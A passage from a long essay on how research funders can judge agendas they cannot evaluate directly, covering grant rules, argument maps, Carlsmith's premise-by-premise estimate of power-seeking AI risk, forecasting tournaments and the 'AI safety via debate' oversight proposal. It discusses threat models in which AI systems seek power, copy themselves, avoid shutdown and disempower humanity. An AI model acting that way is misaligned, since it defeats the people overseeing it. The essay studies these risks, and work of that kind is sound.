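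Some American government agencies also rely on individual judgement. The White House's *Science* (2026), a report on research policy, praises the defence agency DARPA for letting programme managers fund risky projects without a review panel's consensus. The best evidence comes from ARPA-E, a similar agency for energy research. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Haining Wang, 2026) describes a study which found that ARPA-E's programme directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about and called creative, and that these choices did not significantly reduce short-term project performance. However, energy projects usually have technical targets that an outsider can check, so their programme directors are easier to supervise than an officer who funds mathematical logic.

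Regranting extends the same idea to people outside the organisation. A funder gives several regrantors a budget each to grant at their own discretion. The funder only has to judge the regrantors, and the more varied their backgrounds, the more likely one of them is to understand a given agenda. But an applicant rejected by nine regrantors can still try the tenth. If each of ten regrantors independently has a 5% chance of funding a particular bad proposal, the chance that at least one of them funds it is about 40%.

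### One equipped reviewer out of five

Committees can allow the same discretion by changing how many votes a proposal needs. Under a champion rule, a proposal needs only one enthusiastic member's support. By contrast, American law requires a majority of peer reviewers to approve each NIH grant, according to rebuilding.tech's *Experimenting with NIH Funding*.

Suppose five reviewers vote on 100 proposals in mathematical logic, of which 10 are good. Only one reviewer has the background to judge them. She votes for 80% of the good proposals and 10% of the bad ones. The other four cannot tell the difference and each vote for 10% of the proposals, good or bad. All five vote independently. On average, the results are:

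| Rule | Good proposals funded, out of 10 | Bad proposals funded, out of 90 | Share of grants that go to good proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: at least three votes | 0.4 | 0.8 | 36% |
| Champion: at least one vote | 8.7 | 36.9 | 19% |
| The equipped reviewer decides alone | 8.0 | 9.0 | 47% |

The majority rule rejects nearly everything, because a good proposal needs three votes, and at least two must come by chance from reviewers other than the equipped one. The champion rule funds most of the good proposals, but it also funds 37 bad ones. It funds about 28 of these against the equipped reviewer's advice, because a reviewer who did not understand them supported them. Assuming bad proposals are worth nothing, the champion rule pays for itself only if a good one is worth more than about five times the cost of a grant.

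Letting the reviewer with the relevant background decide alone is much better than either alternative, but the funder has to identify that reviewer. This is again the problem of choosing between experts, though it may be easier to find out who has studied logic than whether an agenda in logic is any good.

Venture capitalists often use the champion rule. For *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (2020), Malenko, Nanda and colleagues surveyed 55 of the largest firms investing in American start-ups and got 35 replies. For the earliest investments, 60% of the firms let a single partner go ahead whatever the others thought, and another 30% did so unless somebody vetoed it. The same firms mostly switched to majority or unanimous votes for more mature companies.

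Malenko and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each partner sees a different feature of a company, such as its team or its market. The company's value is the sum of these features and others that nobody sees. They assume that extremely high values are fairly common. An outstanding company then usually has one extraordinary strength and several mediocre features, so most partners will be unimpressed. In their example, a fund with five partners makes 25 investments. Its chance of at least one tenfold return is 55.7% under the champion rule, 20.2% under majority voting and 15% under unanimous voting.

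The model is more favourable to the champion rule than the logic example is, because each partner in the model knows something about the company. Four of the five logic reviewers know nothing useful, so their enthusiasm is not evidence of merit. The champion rule also stops being the best rule in the model if partners gain enough personally from getting their pet projects funded, which is a real danger in a small research field.

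Voters may become more cautious when a single yes vote is enough to invest. Piezunka and Schilke, in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, asked 140 business students, in teams of three to five, to vote on nine start-ups. Students voted for an average of 3.89 start-ups when their team needed two votes to invest, and 2.86 when it needed one. When the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson lowered its threshold to one vote because it kept missing good companies, its partners became much less willing to vote yes.

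Whether this caution helps depends on who becomes cautious. If the four unequipped reviewers in the example voted for only 2% of proposals, the champion rule would fund about 8 good proposals and 15 bad ones, so 35% of the grants would go to good ones. If the equipped reviewer became cautious instead, the rule would no longer serve its purpose. Piezunka and Schilke expected poorly informed voters to react more strongly, which would be better for a funder.

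### Golden tickets

A golden ticket is a champion's vote that each reviewer can use only once. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has offered one since 2017 in a programme for unconventional research. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), three members of a 21-person panel rate each anonymous application. Each member has one "decisive vote", and the foundation tries to fund every application that receives one, provided the applicant's CV passes a final screening. Only the reviewer who uses the vote has to understand the proposal, though the others have to accept the rule.

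Tickets do more to limit the number of bad grants than to improve the average grant. In the logic example, five reviewers could fund at most five proposals with their tickets. The equipped reviewer's choice would have a 47% chance of being good and the other four would each have a 10% chance, so on average fewer than one of the five would be good.

In *Wildcard in the review panel*, Feliciani (2026) distinguishes tickets that reviewers use before they know their colleagues' opinions from tickets they use during or after the discussion. A reviewer who decides early may waste her ticket on a proposal that would have won anyway. If she waits, she may lose confidence when she learns that everyone else dislikes her favourite. Feliciani suggests asking her to explain why she expects the panel to reject the proposal and why it deserves funding anyway. That would be useful for an obscure agenda,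 because the funder can check a reason such as "the others have not studied logic".

The White House report recommends golden tickets, and a directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF) is already piloting them, according to COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities*. The NSF has promised that a new Office of Metascience will expand the initiatives that work and end those that do not. Feliciani warns that golden tickets change so few decisions that a funder will need many years to collect enough cases to tell whether they work.

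Wang therefore tested the reasoning behind golden tickets on a different kind of decision, whether a conference accepts a paper. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine learning conference, publishes reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects. Wang took 10,625 papers rejected from 2017 to 2024 and asked which ones a funder should have chosen to fill a fixed number of extra places. Wang measured success by a paper's citation percentile among that year's submissions after two years.

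One rule selected the rejected papers with the highest average scores. Another selected papers with a single enthusiastic reviewer, ranking them by the gap between their highest and second-highest scores after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. With extra places equal to 10% of the papers accepted each year, the papers selected by average score ended up 7.75 percentile points higher on average than those selected by the gap (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). The papers selected by the gap did about as well as papers chosen at random.

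Wang also compared 698 pairs of rejected papers. The papers in each pair had the same average score, but only one had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. The difference in citations was close to zero. So a lone supporter's high score seems to add little information about citations beyond the average score.

The 7.75-point gap overstates the case against real golden tickets, though. Wang removed what the average score could predict, so the lone-enthusiast rule could use only the extra information in the enthusiast's score. Real ticket holders can also consider a proposal's general merit. When Wang ranked papers by their highest single score without removing anything, the chosen papers beat a lottery by 5.6 points, compared with 6.6 for the runners-up.

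Wang notes further limits. No citation record could be found for about 30% of the rejected papers. The analysis used scores, so it could not show which paper a reviewer would have picked with only one ticket to use. It also measured average citations, while supporters of golden tickets hope for a few exceptional results.

For a funder facing an obscure agenda, the reviewers' anonymity may matter most. In the logic example, a proposal with exactly one vote has about a 16% chance of being good, compared with 10% for a random proposal. The chance is 47% if the vote is the equipped reviewer's, but about 2% if it is anyone else's, because the equipped reviewer has then said no. Wang had no way to separate these cases, and neither does a golden ticket rule that treats all reviewers alike.

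### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among some or all of the rest. Reviewers only have to decide whether a proposal is sound enough to enter the draw. A reviewer who cannot follow an agenda can honestly say that she found no serious flaw, and her lukewarm review need not rule the agenda out. But if she treats her own confusion as a flaw, the agenda will not enter the draw.

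Lotteries make most sense near the cut-off, where the outcome already depends heavily on luck. Wang cites an Australian analysis of 2,705 applications, which estimated that 59% of the 620 winners would sometimes have lost with different reviewers, and that only 9% of all applications would have won every time.

Some evidence also suggests that funders lose little by choosing differently near the funding cutoff. When an American stimulus programme provided extra money, the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute funded 165 grants that would normally have missed the cutoff, alongside 458 that met it. Researchers found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar between the two groups. The institute did not choose the extra grants at random, and the comparison does not prove that the two groups were equally good.

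A lottery selects weaker proposals if too many enter it. For extra places equal to 1% of acceptances, those of Wang's rejected papers with the highest average scores did nearly 11 percentile points better than a random draw from all the rejected papers. Researchers in Switzerland have therefore proposed drawing lots only among proposals whose scores are too close to separate reliably.

Most of the evidence from funding lotteries in use is about what researchers think of them. The Health Research Council of New Zealand runs one scheme by ballot after peer review, and its applicants favour the ballot by about two to one. Scientists in another survey generally rejected purely random funding but accepted random selection after a first review. Neither result shows whether ballot winners do better research than a panel's choices would have. To test that, a funder could have a panel rank the proposals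 in the draw, keep the ranking secret, and check years later whether the winners the panel had ranked higher did better research.

### Small first grants with renewal

A funder can also start with a small grant and decide later whether to continue. At first she only has to believe that the agenda might be good and that a year's work would help her find out. Open Philanthropy's first $500,000 for MIRI worked partly in this way. Venture capitalists similarly let one partner back a young company and ask for broader agreement later, when the company often has customers and revenue.

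Funding agendas in stages saves money only if the first year helps distinguish good agendas from bad ones. Suppose there are 100 agendas, 10 of them good, and each would cost $500,000 to fund fully. The funder gives each $100,000 for a year and pays the remaining $400,000 only to those that show progress. If 80% of the good agendas and 30% of the bad ones show progress, she spends $24 million and fully funds 8 good agendas. A lottery for full grants would fund about 5 good ones with the same money. If only 30% of the good agendas show progress too, she spends $22 million and fully funds 3 good ones, compared with an expected 4.4 from a lottery.

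Agendas like Alice's may well belong to the second case. They can be good and still have nothing to show an outsider after a year, so Wentworth's selection would return at the first renewal. Longer grants reduce this pressure. The White House report cites research that found that investigators given longer support and more tolerance for early failure had more successes and more failures. Wang calls this research the clearest evidence that a funding rule can increase the rate of exceptional work.

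The claimant can make renewal fairer by saying at the start what a funder without the background should expect to see. The applicant in logic might predict that within a year he will either prove a particular theorem or show that his approach to it fails. The funder could have the result checked, and a well-explained failure need not count against the applicant.

### Paying for results afterwards

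Retrospective funding does the most to remove the need to persuade anyone beforehand. The funder promises a prize or pays for valuable work once it exists, so she has to recognise a good result but not predict it. The White House report also recommends testing prizes, according to *OSTP Releases “Science: A New Golden Age” Report*, a notice from AERA, an association of education researchers.

Somebody still has to pay the researchers until they succeed. A backer who puts $500,000 into an agenda with a 10% chance of success needs a prize of at least $5 million to break even on average. If the backer thinks the funder will recognise only half of all successes, the prize has to be $10 million. The backer, rather than the funder, now needs the background to judge the agenda in advance, and loses money by judging badly.

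Prizes suit a stated theorem much better than the applicant's larger claim about AI safety, because even if nothing goes wrong with AI, people will disagree about why. A funder who pays only for results she can recognise will also draw researchers towards problems with recognisable results, as does a funder who demands an easily understood case for funding.

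## Argument maps and premise-by-premise estimates

A funder who has to decide before any results exist can try to make the argument easier to inspect by listing its claims, working out which depend on which, and judging them one at a time. An argument map is a diagram or structured list that shows which claims support or oppose others. As with reasoning transparency, the funder can then ask a specialist about the claims she cannot judge herself.

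### How to build a map

The mapper starts with the conclusion, for example "solving these logic problems would make AI systems safer", and writes the reasons for it underneath. A reason often consists of several co-premises, which support the conclusion only if all of them hold. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) group co-premises under a single bracket labelled "because" and give each independent reason its own bracket. The grouping matters because refuting one co-premise defeats the whole reason it belongs to but leaves any independent reasons intact.

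The next step is to add the premises that the claimant left unstated, which Cullen and colleagues draw with dashed borders, and then the objections. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates two kinds of objection with the argument that it must have rained because the lawn is wet. An opponent can deny that the lawn is wet, or she can grant that it is and point out that the sprinkler ran all night. The second objection, which philosophers call an undercut, attacks the step from the premise to the conclusion.

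Finally, the mapper marks the cruxes, the premises that would change a person's conclusion if she changed her mind about them. Two people can agree on every box and arrow and still have different cruxes, so the mapper can't identify cruxes by their position on the map and has to ask each person which claims would change their decision if false.

Argument maps can use several notations. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin sorted the parts of an argument by their role: the claim, the grounds for it, the warrant that justifies the step from grounds to claim, and the rebuttals that describe when the step fails. His scheme prompts the mapper to look for missing parts. *GroundWork* (2026) notes that documents often leave warrants, assumptions and rebuttals unstated.

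Support trees have fewer kinds of parts, mostly claims that support or oppose other claims, so they can grow much larger. Rationale is a program for drawing them, Kialo is a website where the public adds arguments for and against a thesis, and Argdown is a syntax for writing maps in plain text.

Engineers use Goal Structuring Notation for safety cases, which argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They put a goal at the top, such as "this signalling system is acceptably safe", and divide it into smaller goals until each one rests on evidence, such as a test report. A theoretical research agenda fits this notation badly, because many of its branches would end in somebody's judgement.

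### Dewey's map of the case for MIRI's agenda

In 2017 Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy published a short reconstruction of the case for "highly reliable agent design", the part of MIRI's agenda that aimed at a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. In outline, it ran:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people will be unable to intervene once many plausible systems become capable enough.
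2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make an advanced system catastrophically misaligned.
4. Without such a description, therefore, designers are likely to cause a catastrophe.

The first three claims are co-premises for the fourth. For example, if people could correct mistakes later, the other two claims would not make a catastrophe likely. To get from the fourth claim to "fund this research", a mapper has to add that the research can produce such a description, that the description will apply to the systems people actually build, and that no other research could serve the same purpose.

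Dewey's doubts were mostly about these additional premises. He agreed that advanced AI would have a huge impact, that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried if they couldn't describe a system in a way that justified confidence in it. But he knew of no case where a complete description of the kind MIRI wanted had helped anyone fix or design an AI system. He also thought researchers might instead train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. An officer who read only the four claims might have spent her day studying how dangerous AI is, a question on which Dewey and MIRI largely agreed.

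Dewey also objected that few AI researchers supported the agenda, then considered a reason to doubt this objection. Few philosophers supported MIRI's work on decision theory either, yet he was fairly sure it was a significant step forward. Researchers may have ignored MIRI for social reasons or because of its writing style. Dewey answered that a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory had persuaded him of its value, and that he had no comparable evidence for agent design. A map can show this exchange in a few boxes, but a reader still has to trust those philosophers' judgement.

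His reconstruction was short because the more detailed cases did not seem to capture MIRI's views well and the staff did not find them very understandable or persuasive. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours drafting those cases.

Nate Soares's public reply gives some idea of what the short version left out. He called it a decent summary but would have changed the third claim to say that many small-looking mistakes early in the design can leave a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the early-1970s choice of how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. He thought the most likely result of a serious design flaw was a system that did not work. An evaluator who refuted Dewey's third claim would have refuted something MIRI did not quite believe. Whoever draws the map can avoid this by having the claimant correct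 it before anyone judges it.

The other omission is harder to repair. Soares wrote that MIRI often focused on kinds of failure that were easy to foresee, but did not match each research problem to a particular failure. This confused Dewey, who asked for examples. In reply, MIRI described a system whose objective matches its designers' wishes while it is weak and departs from them as it becomes more capable. MIRI expected a better theory of reasoning to help with many such failures at once. A map of this view would need a faint arrow from nearly every research problem to nearly every kind of failure. The case depends on how much support the arrows provide together, and estimating that takes the sort of trained judgement that MIRI had trouble passing on.

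### Whether maps improve reasoning

Most of the evidence on mapping comes from classrooms. Between 2013 and 2017, Cullen and colleagues taught a 12-week seminar to 105 first-year students at Princeton, who mapped arguments from professional philosophy papers. The students spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets and received individual feedback. Before and after the course, they and 56 students who did not take it answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

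The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the others 0.5 more, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations (95% interval 0.37 to 1.04). The seminar students had started slightly lower, and adjusting for this reduced their advantage to 1.5 questions. In a separate comparison, a grader who did not know who had written each essay scored 15 seminar essays 0.87 standard deviations higher than 44 essays from a lecture course.

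Cullen and colleagues could not assign students to the seminar at random. The comparison students did not receive equally intensive training in argument analysis without diagrams, so practice and feedback, rather than the diagrams, may explain much of the gain. Many earlier studies had no comparison group and used a reasoning test other than the LSAT. When researchers gave students both tests, the gains on the LSAT were only a third as large.

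Reviews of research on teaching with argument maps are favourable, but some of the comparisons behind them are indirect. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, report benefits for university students and intelligence analysts who practised intensively. Some of the studies they cite had comparison groups, and others compared gains with averages from meta-analyses of other teaching. Surovell (2023), in *Argumentation.io*, a post introducing a mapping app, says mapping is "about twice as effective" as other methods at improving critical thinking. A funder could not easily train her staff this way, because instructors with strong mapping skills are in short supply, according to van Gelder (2015) in *Using argument mapping to improve critical thinking skills*.

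An LSAT question also differs greatly from a research agenda. It asks what follows from a short passage or what would weaken it, and requires no other knowledge of the subject. After such a course, the officer would probably notice sooner that Dewey's four claims do not add up to a reason for a grant, but she would be no better at judging whether a theory of ideal reasoning will apply to neural networks. The essays are closer to her task because the students had to understand difficult texts, but the grader did not ask them to check whether the premises were true.

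Evaluators will more often receive an argument map than draw one. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, tested ready-made maps on 204 people who solved puzzles with the help of an AI system's explanations. Each person answered a puzzle alone, read an explanation either as text or as a map with the same content, and could then change their answer. Five of the 15 explanations supported a wrong answer.

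On verbal logic puzzles, people with maps followed wrong explanations 14 percentage points less often overall and 20 points less often on the hard puzzles. Maps made no clear difference on the easy ones. But on visual puzzles, where people had to find the pattern in a grid of shapes, those with maps rejected correct explanations 19 points more often.

The question in each verbal puzzle contained every fact a reader needed, so she could check each box of the map against it. In the visual puzzles, she had to translate between abstract statements and a picture, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the map made this harder. An officer who cannot compare the boxes with anything she knows may not be helped by a map either. She also could not tell from her own impression whether the map helped, since people in the experiment were less satisfied with maps on the verbal puzzles, where the maps helped,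 and more satisfied with them on the visual ones.

### Maps drafted by language models

Language models can now draft an argument map in minutes, which removes much of the labour. Pirozelli and colleagues built a system that finds the claims in a text, identifies the main conclusion, then works down from it, determining at each step which remaining claims support or attack the current one. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, averaging 332 characters, it found the right conclusion 92.5% of the time. Judged against the textbook's diagrams, 80.6% of the links between claims were correct.

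It did much worse on student essays. Its score for finding links was below 1 out of 100, largely because the test required it to mark exactly the same stretches of text as human annotators. When the researchers supplied the correct claims, the score rose to only about 23. The maps' structure also varied considerably between runs. The researchers used GPT-5 and older or smaller models, which are well behind the best available now, so newer models may do better. But a case for a research agenda is longer than a student essay and leaves more unstated.

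Some tools use software to check the model's work. *ReviewScore* (2025) describes a system that reconstructs the arguments in reviewers' comments on papers. With detailed instructions alone, the model mostly failed to produce reconstructions that were both logically valid and faithful to the original. The developers then had the model translate the premises into formal logic, used a solver to test whether the conclusion followed, and sent unfaithful versions back for another attempt. Every reconstruction was then valid, and human annotators rated their faithfulness 4.5 out of 5 on average.

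Validity is a weak guarantee, though, because anyone can make an argument valid by adding the premise "if all of the above is true, then the conclusion is true". For an obscure agenda, the whole disagreement may be about that added premise.

Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested whether a language model can check finished maps. They planted structural faults, such as claims that support each other in a circle, in copies of 112 small maps drawn by people. The model caught at least 96% of each kind of fault. It also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct maps, and its verdict changed on about 6% of the correct maps when they repeated the request. An ordinary program found every fault with no false alarms, in about a thousandth of a second per map. Bąba and Chudziak would therefore use such programs to check structure, and use language models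 and people for questions such as whether the map matches the text.

A map can pass all these checks and still support a false conclusion. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 draft 180 maps and found structural problems in only five. They had told it to defend a wrong answer in 60 of the maps. It used invented or incorrect evidence in 43% of those 60, and drew a wrong conclusion from sound evidence in half. The coders could spot these errors because they knew the answers to the puzzles.

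### Putting numbers on the premises

Once the premises are listed, an evaluator can give each a probability. Dewey put roughly 25% on agent design being applicable to advanced AI systems. Considering how few AI researchers supported it, he gave about a 20% chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned systems if they did relatively little other alignment research. He was about 75% confident that other research was more promising, and accounting for that research lowered his estimate to about 10%, which he considered the relevant number for the decision.

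He did not get the 10% by multiplying. If the rival research had an independent 75% chance of making agent design unnecessary, his 20% would have fallen to 5%. But the two questions are probably connected, because much of his hope for agent design came from the possibility that advanced AI will not look like today's, and the rival research suited today's systems. Agent design would then be most likely to apply where its rival was most likely to fail.

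Probability theory allows for such connections. For three premises, the rule is:

probability that A, B and C are all true = probability of A × probability of B if A is true × probability of C if A and B are true

People often multiply the probabilities of an argument's premises and forget that this requires the premises to be independent. Suppose two premises each have a 50% chance of being true. The chance that both are true is 25% if they are independent, but 50% if they must be either both true or both false.

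Small errors also compound when an evaluator multiplies the estimates. Ten premises at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%, so an evaluator who puts every premise at 80% when it should be 90% gets an answer about three times too low. Errors in both directions would partly cancel, but a habit of caution or generosity shifts every estimate the same way.

The product is only the probability that all the argument's premises are true, and the conclusion may be true for another reason. If the ten premises have a 35% chance of all being true, and the conclusion would still have a 20% chance of being true if any were false, the conclusion's probability is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.2, or 48%.

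MIRI's researchers were much more optimistic than Dewey. Because he considered them thoughtful people with a good record on AI risk, their optimism significantly raised the lowest probability he was willing to give, and his 10% already reflects it. If the officer raised that 10% because MIRI was confident, she would count MIRI's confidence twice.

The number also didn't determine how much to give. Dewey thought agent design would bring fewer new people into the field than other safety research would, but that other funders were more likely to neglect it. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

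### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known premise-by-premise argument in 2021. He divided the claim that AI systems will seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. The result was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% a year later, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*.

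Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead. Carlsmith (2023) reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise | Carlsmith in 2021 | Superforecasters' median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
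| They will have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems will seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

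The breakdown shows where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree much better than the totals do. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. The largest difference is on the fifth, where his figure is eight times theirs. An evaluator with one day would do well to spend it on that premise, which concerns whether people could stop AI systems that had already done enormous damage. She could leave the sixth premise for later, since Carlsmith regards it as substantially a question of ethics.

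The superforecasters' overall estimate for all six premises was 1%, while multiplying their median estimates for each premise gives 0.2%, so the choice of method changed the answer by a factor of five. This doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly, because a group's median overall estimate need not equal the product of its medians for each premise.

The wording probably mattered too. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that the AI in the first premise would be possible by 2070, but a 40% chance that "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, would exist by then. The definitions differ, though Carlsmith was unsure that they differ enough to explain the gap. People are also unreliable at estimating small probabilities. In one survey, members of the public estimated the risk of human extinction to be about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages.

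Some critics think a chain of premises makes the risk look too small. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that Carlsmith asks what has to happen for a catastrophe, when he could have asked what has to happen for humanity to reach safety. If safety requires five things and each has an 80% chance, the chance of getting all five is 33%. Soares similarly thought there were many separate routes to disaster.

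Carlsmith argues in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that leaving a claim whole can hide how many conditions it depends on. He added a version of the argument with fewer premises, and another that starts from the opposite conclusion. An evaluator would do well to break down both a claim and its opposite and estimate the probability of each. If the two probabilities add up to much more or less than 100%, she has made a mistake.

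Carlsmith read the superforecasters' reviews and moved his risk estimate only a little towards theirs. Their written arguments did not persuade him, he was unsure how much to trust their estimates for such distant events, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would put the risk lower than he did.

### What long exchanges change

If people disagree because one side lacks background, a long, well-organised exchange should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity, exchanged reasons, and could earn money by persuading others. Few people changed their minds. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster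 1%.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

There may also have been too little discussion to change anyone's mind. One participant said their group barely argued, and another said replies often took more than a week. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

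The tournament's early results do not show which group to trust either. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts.

The second attempt was smaller and more intensive. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. Over eight weeks in 2023 they read, wrote and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the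 concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said that the arguments were not what had moved them.

They also looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. On average, the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Most of their disagreement was about later events, so no single early observation could be expected to narrow it much. Both groups thought AI would very probably surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

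Inferential distance does not seem to explain much of the disagreement. The institute found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, though one reader of the full results noticed an omission. The concerned group began its summary of its own position by saying that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, and the sceptics left this out of their summary of that position. People can also summarise a position well without having the trained judgement of those who hold it. Still, most evaluators will never spend 80 hours on one question, so they should not expect a clear explanation to produce agreement.

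Scientists who work with their opponents report somewhat more change in belief. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some had learned the conditions under which each side's theory held. But these scientists could usually run an experiment together, which isn't yet possible for claims about the year 2100.

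An evaluator who only wants to know what two camps disagree about may not need to bring them together. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used software to extract the premises of AI optimists and pessimists from interviews on a popular podcast. As in the institute's project, most of the disagreements were about causes and predictions, and few were about morals. The software does not assess which premises are sound, and people talking to a general audience may leave out their most technical reasons.

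The two groups in the institute's project also disagreed about whether to rely on arguments like Carlsmith's. The concerned participants were more willing to give weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future, and a demonstration of a dangerous AI system would have changed their minds more readily. A better map of the argument would not have settled this, because a sceptic can find every step plausible and still expect one of them to be wrong.

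## How debate lets a judge decide by checking a small part of an argument

A sceptic who expects one step of a long argument to be wrong rarely has time to check every step. In a debate, an opponent who knows the subject looks for the wrong step, and the judge only has to examine what the opponent finds. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Researchers call methods with this aim scalable oversight. Christiano and Amodei had both advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI two years earlier.

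### The original proposal

Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements about it. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and that system wins. In one example, the question is where the judge should go on holiday. The first system answers Alaska and the second Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first system points out that her passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks.

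The debate never covers the beaches or the weather. But if both systems choose the best replies they can find, this one line of argument is evidence about how the others would have gone. Similarly, an amateur can judge a game of Go between two professionals by looking at the final score, even if she can't tell which moves were good.

The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say that only experiments can show where it holds. Where it holds, a system trained to win debates should learn to be honest.

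Debaters can reduce a huge claim to a tiny one by halving it repeatedly. Suppose one system states how many primes there are up to 1,048,576, which is 2 to the 20th power. It must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent says which. They then split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

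### A million steps and 23 queries

In a related method called cross-examination, one side writes out its whole argument before the other replies:

1. The proposer writes down the result of every step.
2. The critic either accepts the argument or names one step as wrong.
3. The judge looks up that step and the earlier results it uses.
4. If the step is wrong, the critic wins. Otherwise the proposer wins.

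*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the judge has to read. It defines the debate query complexity of a question as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) she must look up to be sure of the right answer, provided the honest side plays as well as possible. Each bit she looks up counts as one query.

They describe the argument as a circuit, a network of simple steps called gates. Each gate takes two bits and produces one by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. For a question that a circuit of s gates can answer, they prove that:

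debate query complexity ≤ log₂(s) + 3

The logarithm is the number of bits the critic needs to name one gate. The other three bits are the gate's two inputs and the output the proposer wrote down for it.

A circuit with 1,048,576 gates therefore needs 20 + 3 = 23 queries. Suppose the critic names gate number 700,001, which is an AND gate. The judge reads the 20 bits of that number, finds the gate in the proposer's record, and sees that its inputs are 1 and 0 and its output is 1. The output should be 0, so the critic wins. If the proposer gets every gate right but the circuit's result contradicts the proposer's answer, the critic names the last gate.

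Only the judge's reading is short. The transcript in this example has over a million entries and would take 12 days to read at one entry a second. Query complexity does not count the transcript's length, which can be enormous, or the work of writing and searching it. The theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a more general result about efficient debates, in which the debate's length and the judge's work grow no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the question. Efficient debates can settle every problem that a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long the computation takes. These problems include finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of turns. They prove that the judge needs only a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of n for all these problems.

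The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's reasoning. After an ordinary debate, the proposer writes out every step of the reasoning a careful judge would use to reach a verdict. The critic alleges an error in one step, and the real judge checks only that step. If the full reasoning takes n³ steps and n is about a million, she needs 63 queries.

No method can do much better. A judge who makes q queries, choosing each based on the results so far, could reach fewer than 2 to the power q different places across all possible results. If the answer might depend on any one of a million bits in the question, she needs about 20 queries just to be able to reach them all.

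### The same method applied to a strategic claim

The theorem assumes that every step follows a rule both sides accepted beforehand, as the gates in a circuit and the steps of a machine-checked proof do. The programme officer might hope to use cross-examination on the claim that solving certain logic problems would make AI systems safer, but no such rule covers a step like "Nobody understands how this works, so engineers will make mistakes with it." The judge has to decide for herself whether the second half follows from the first.

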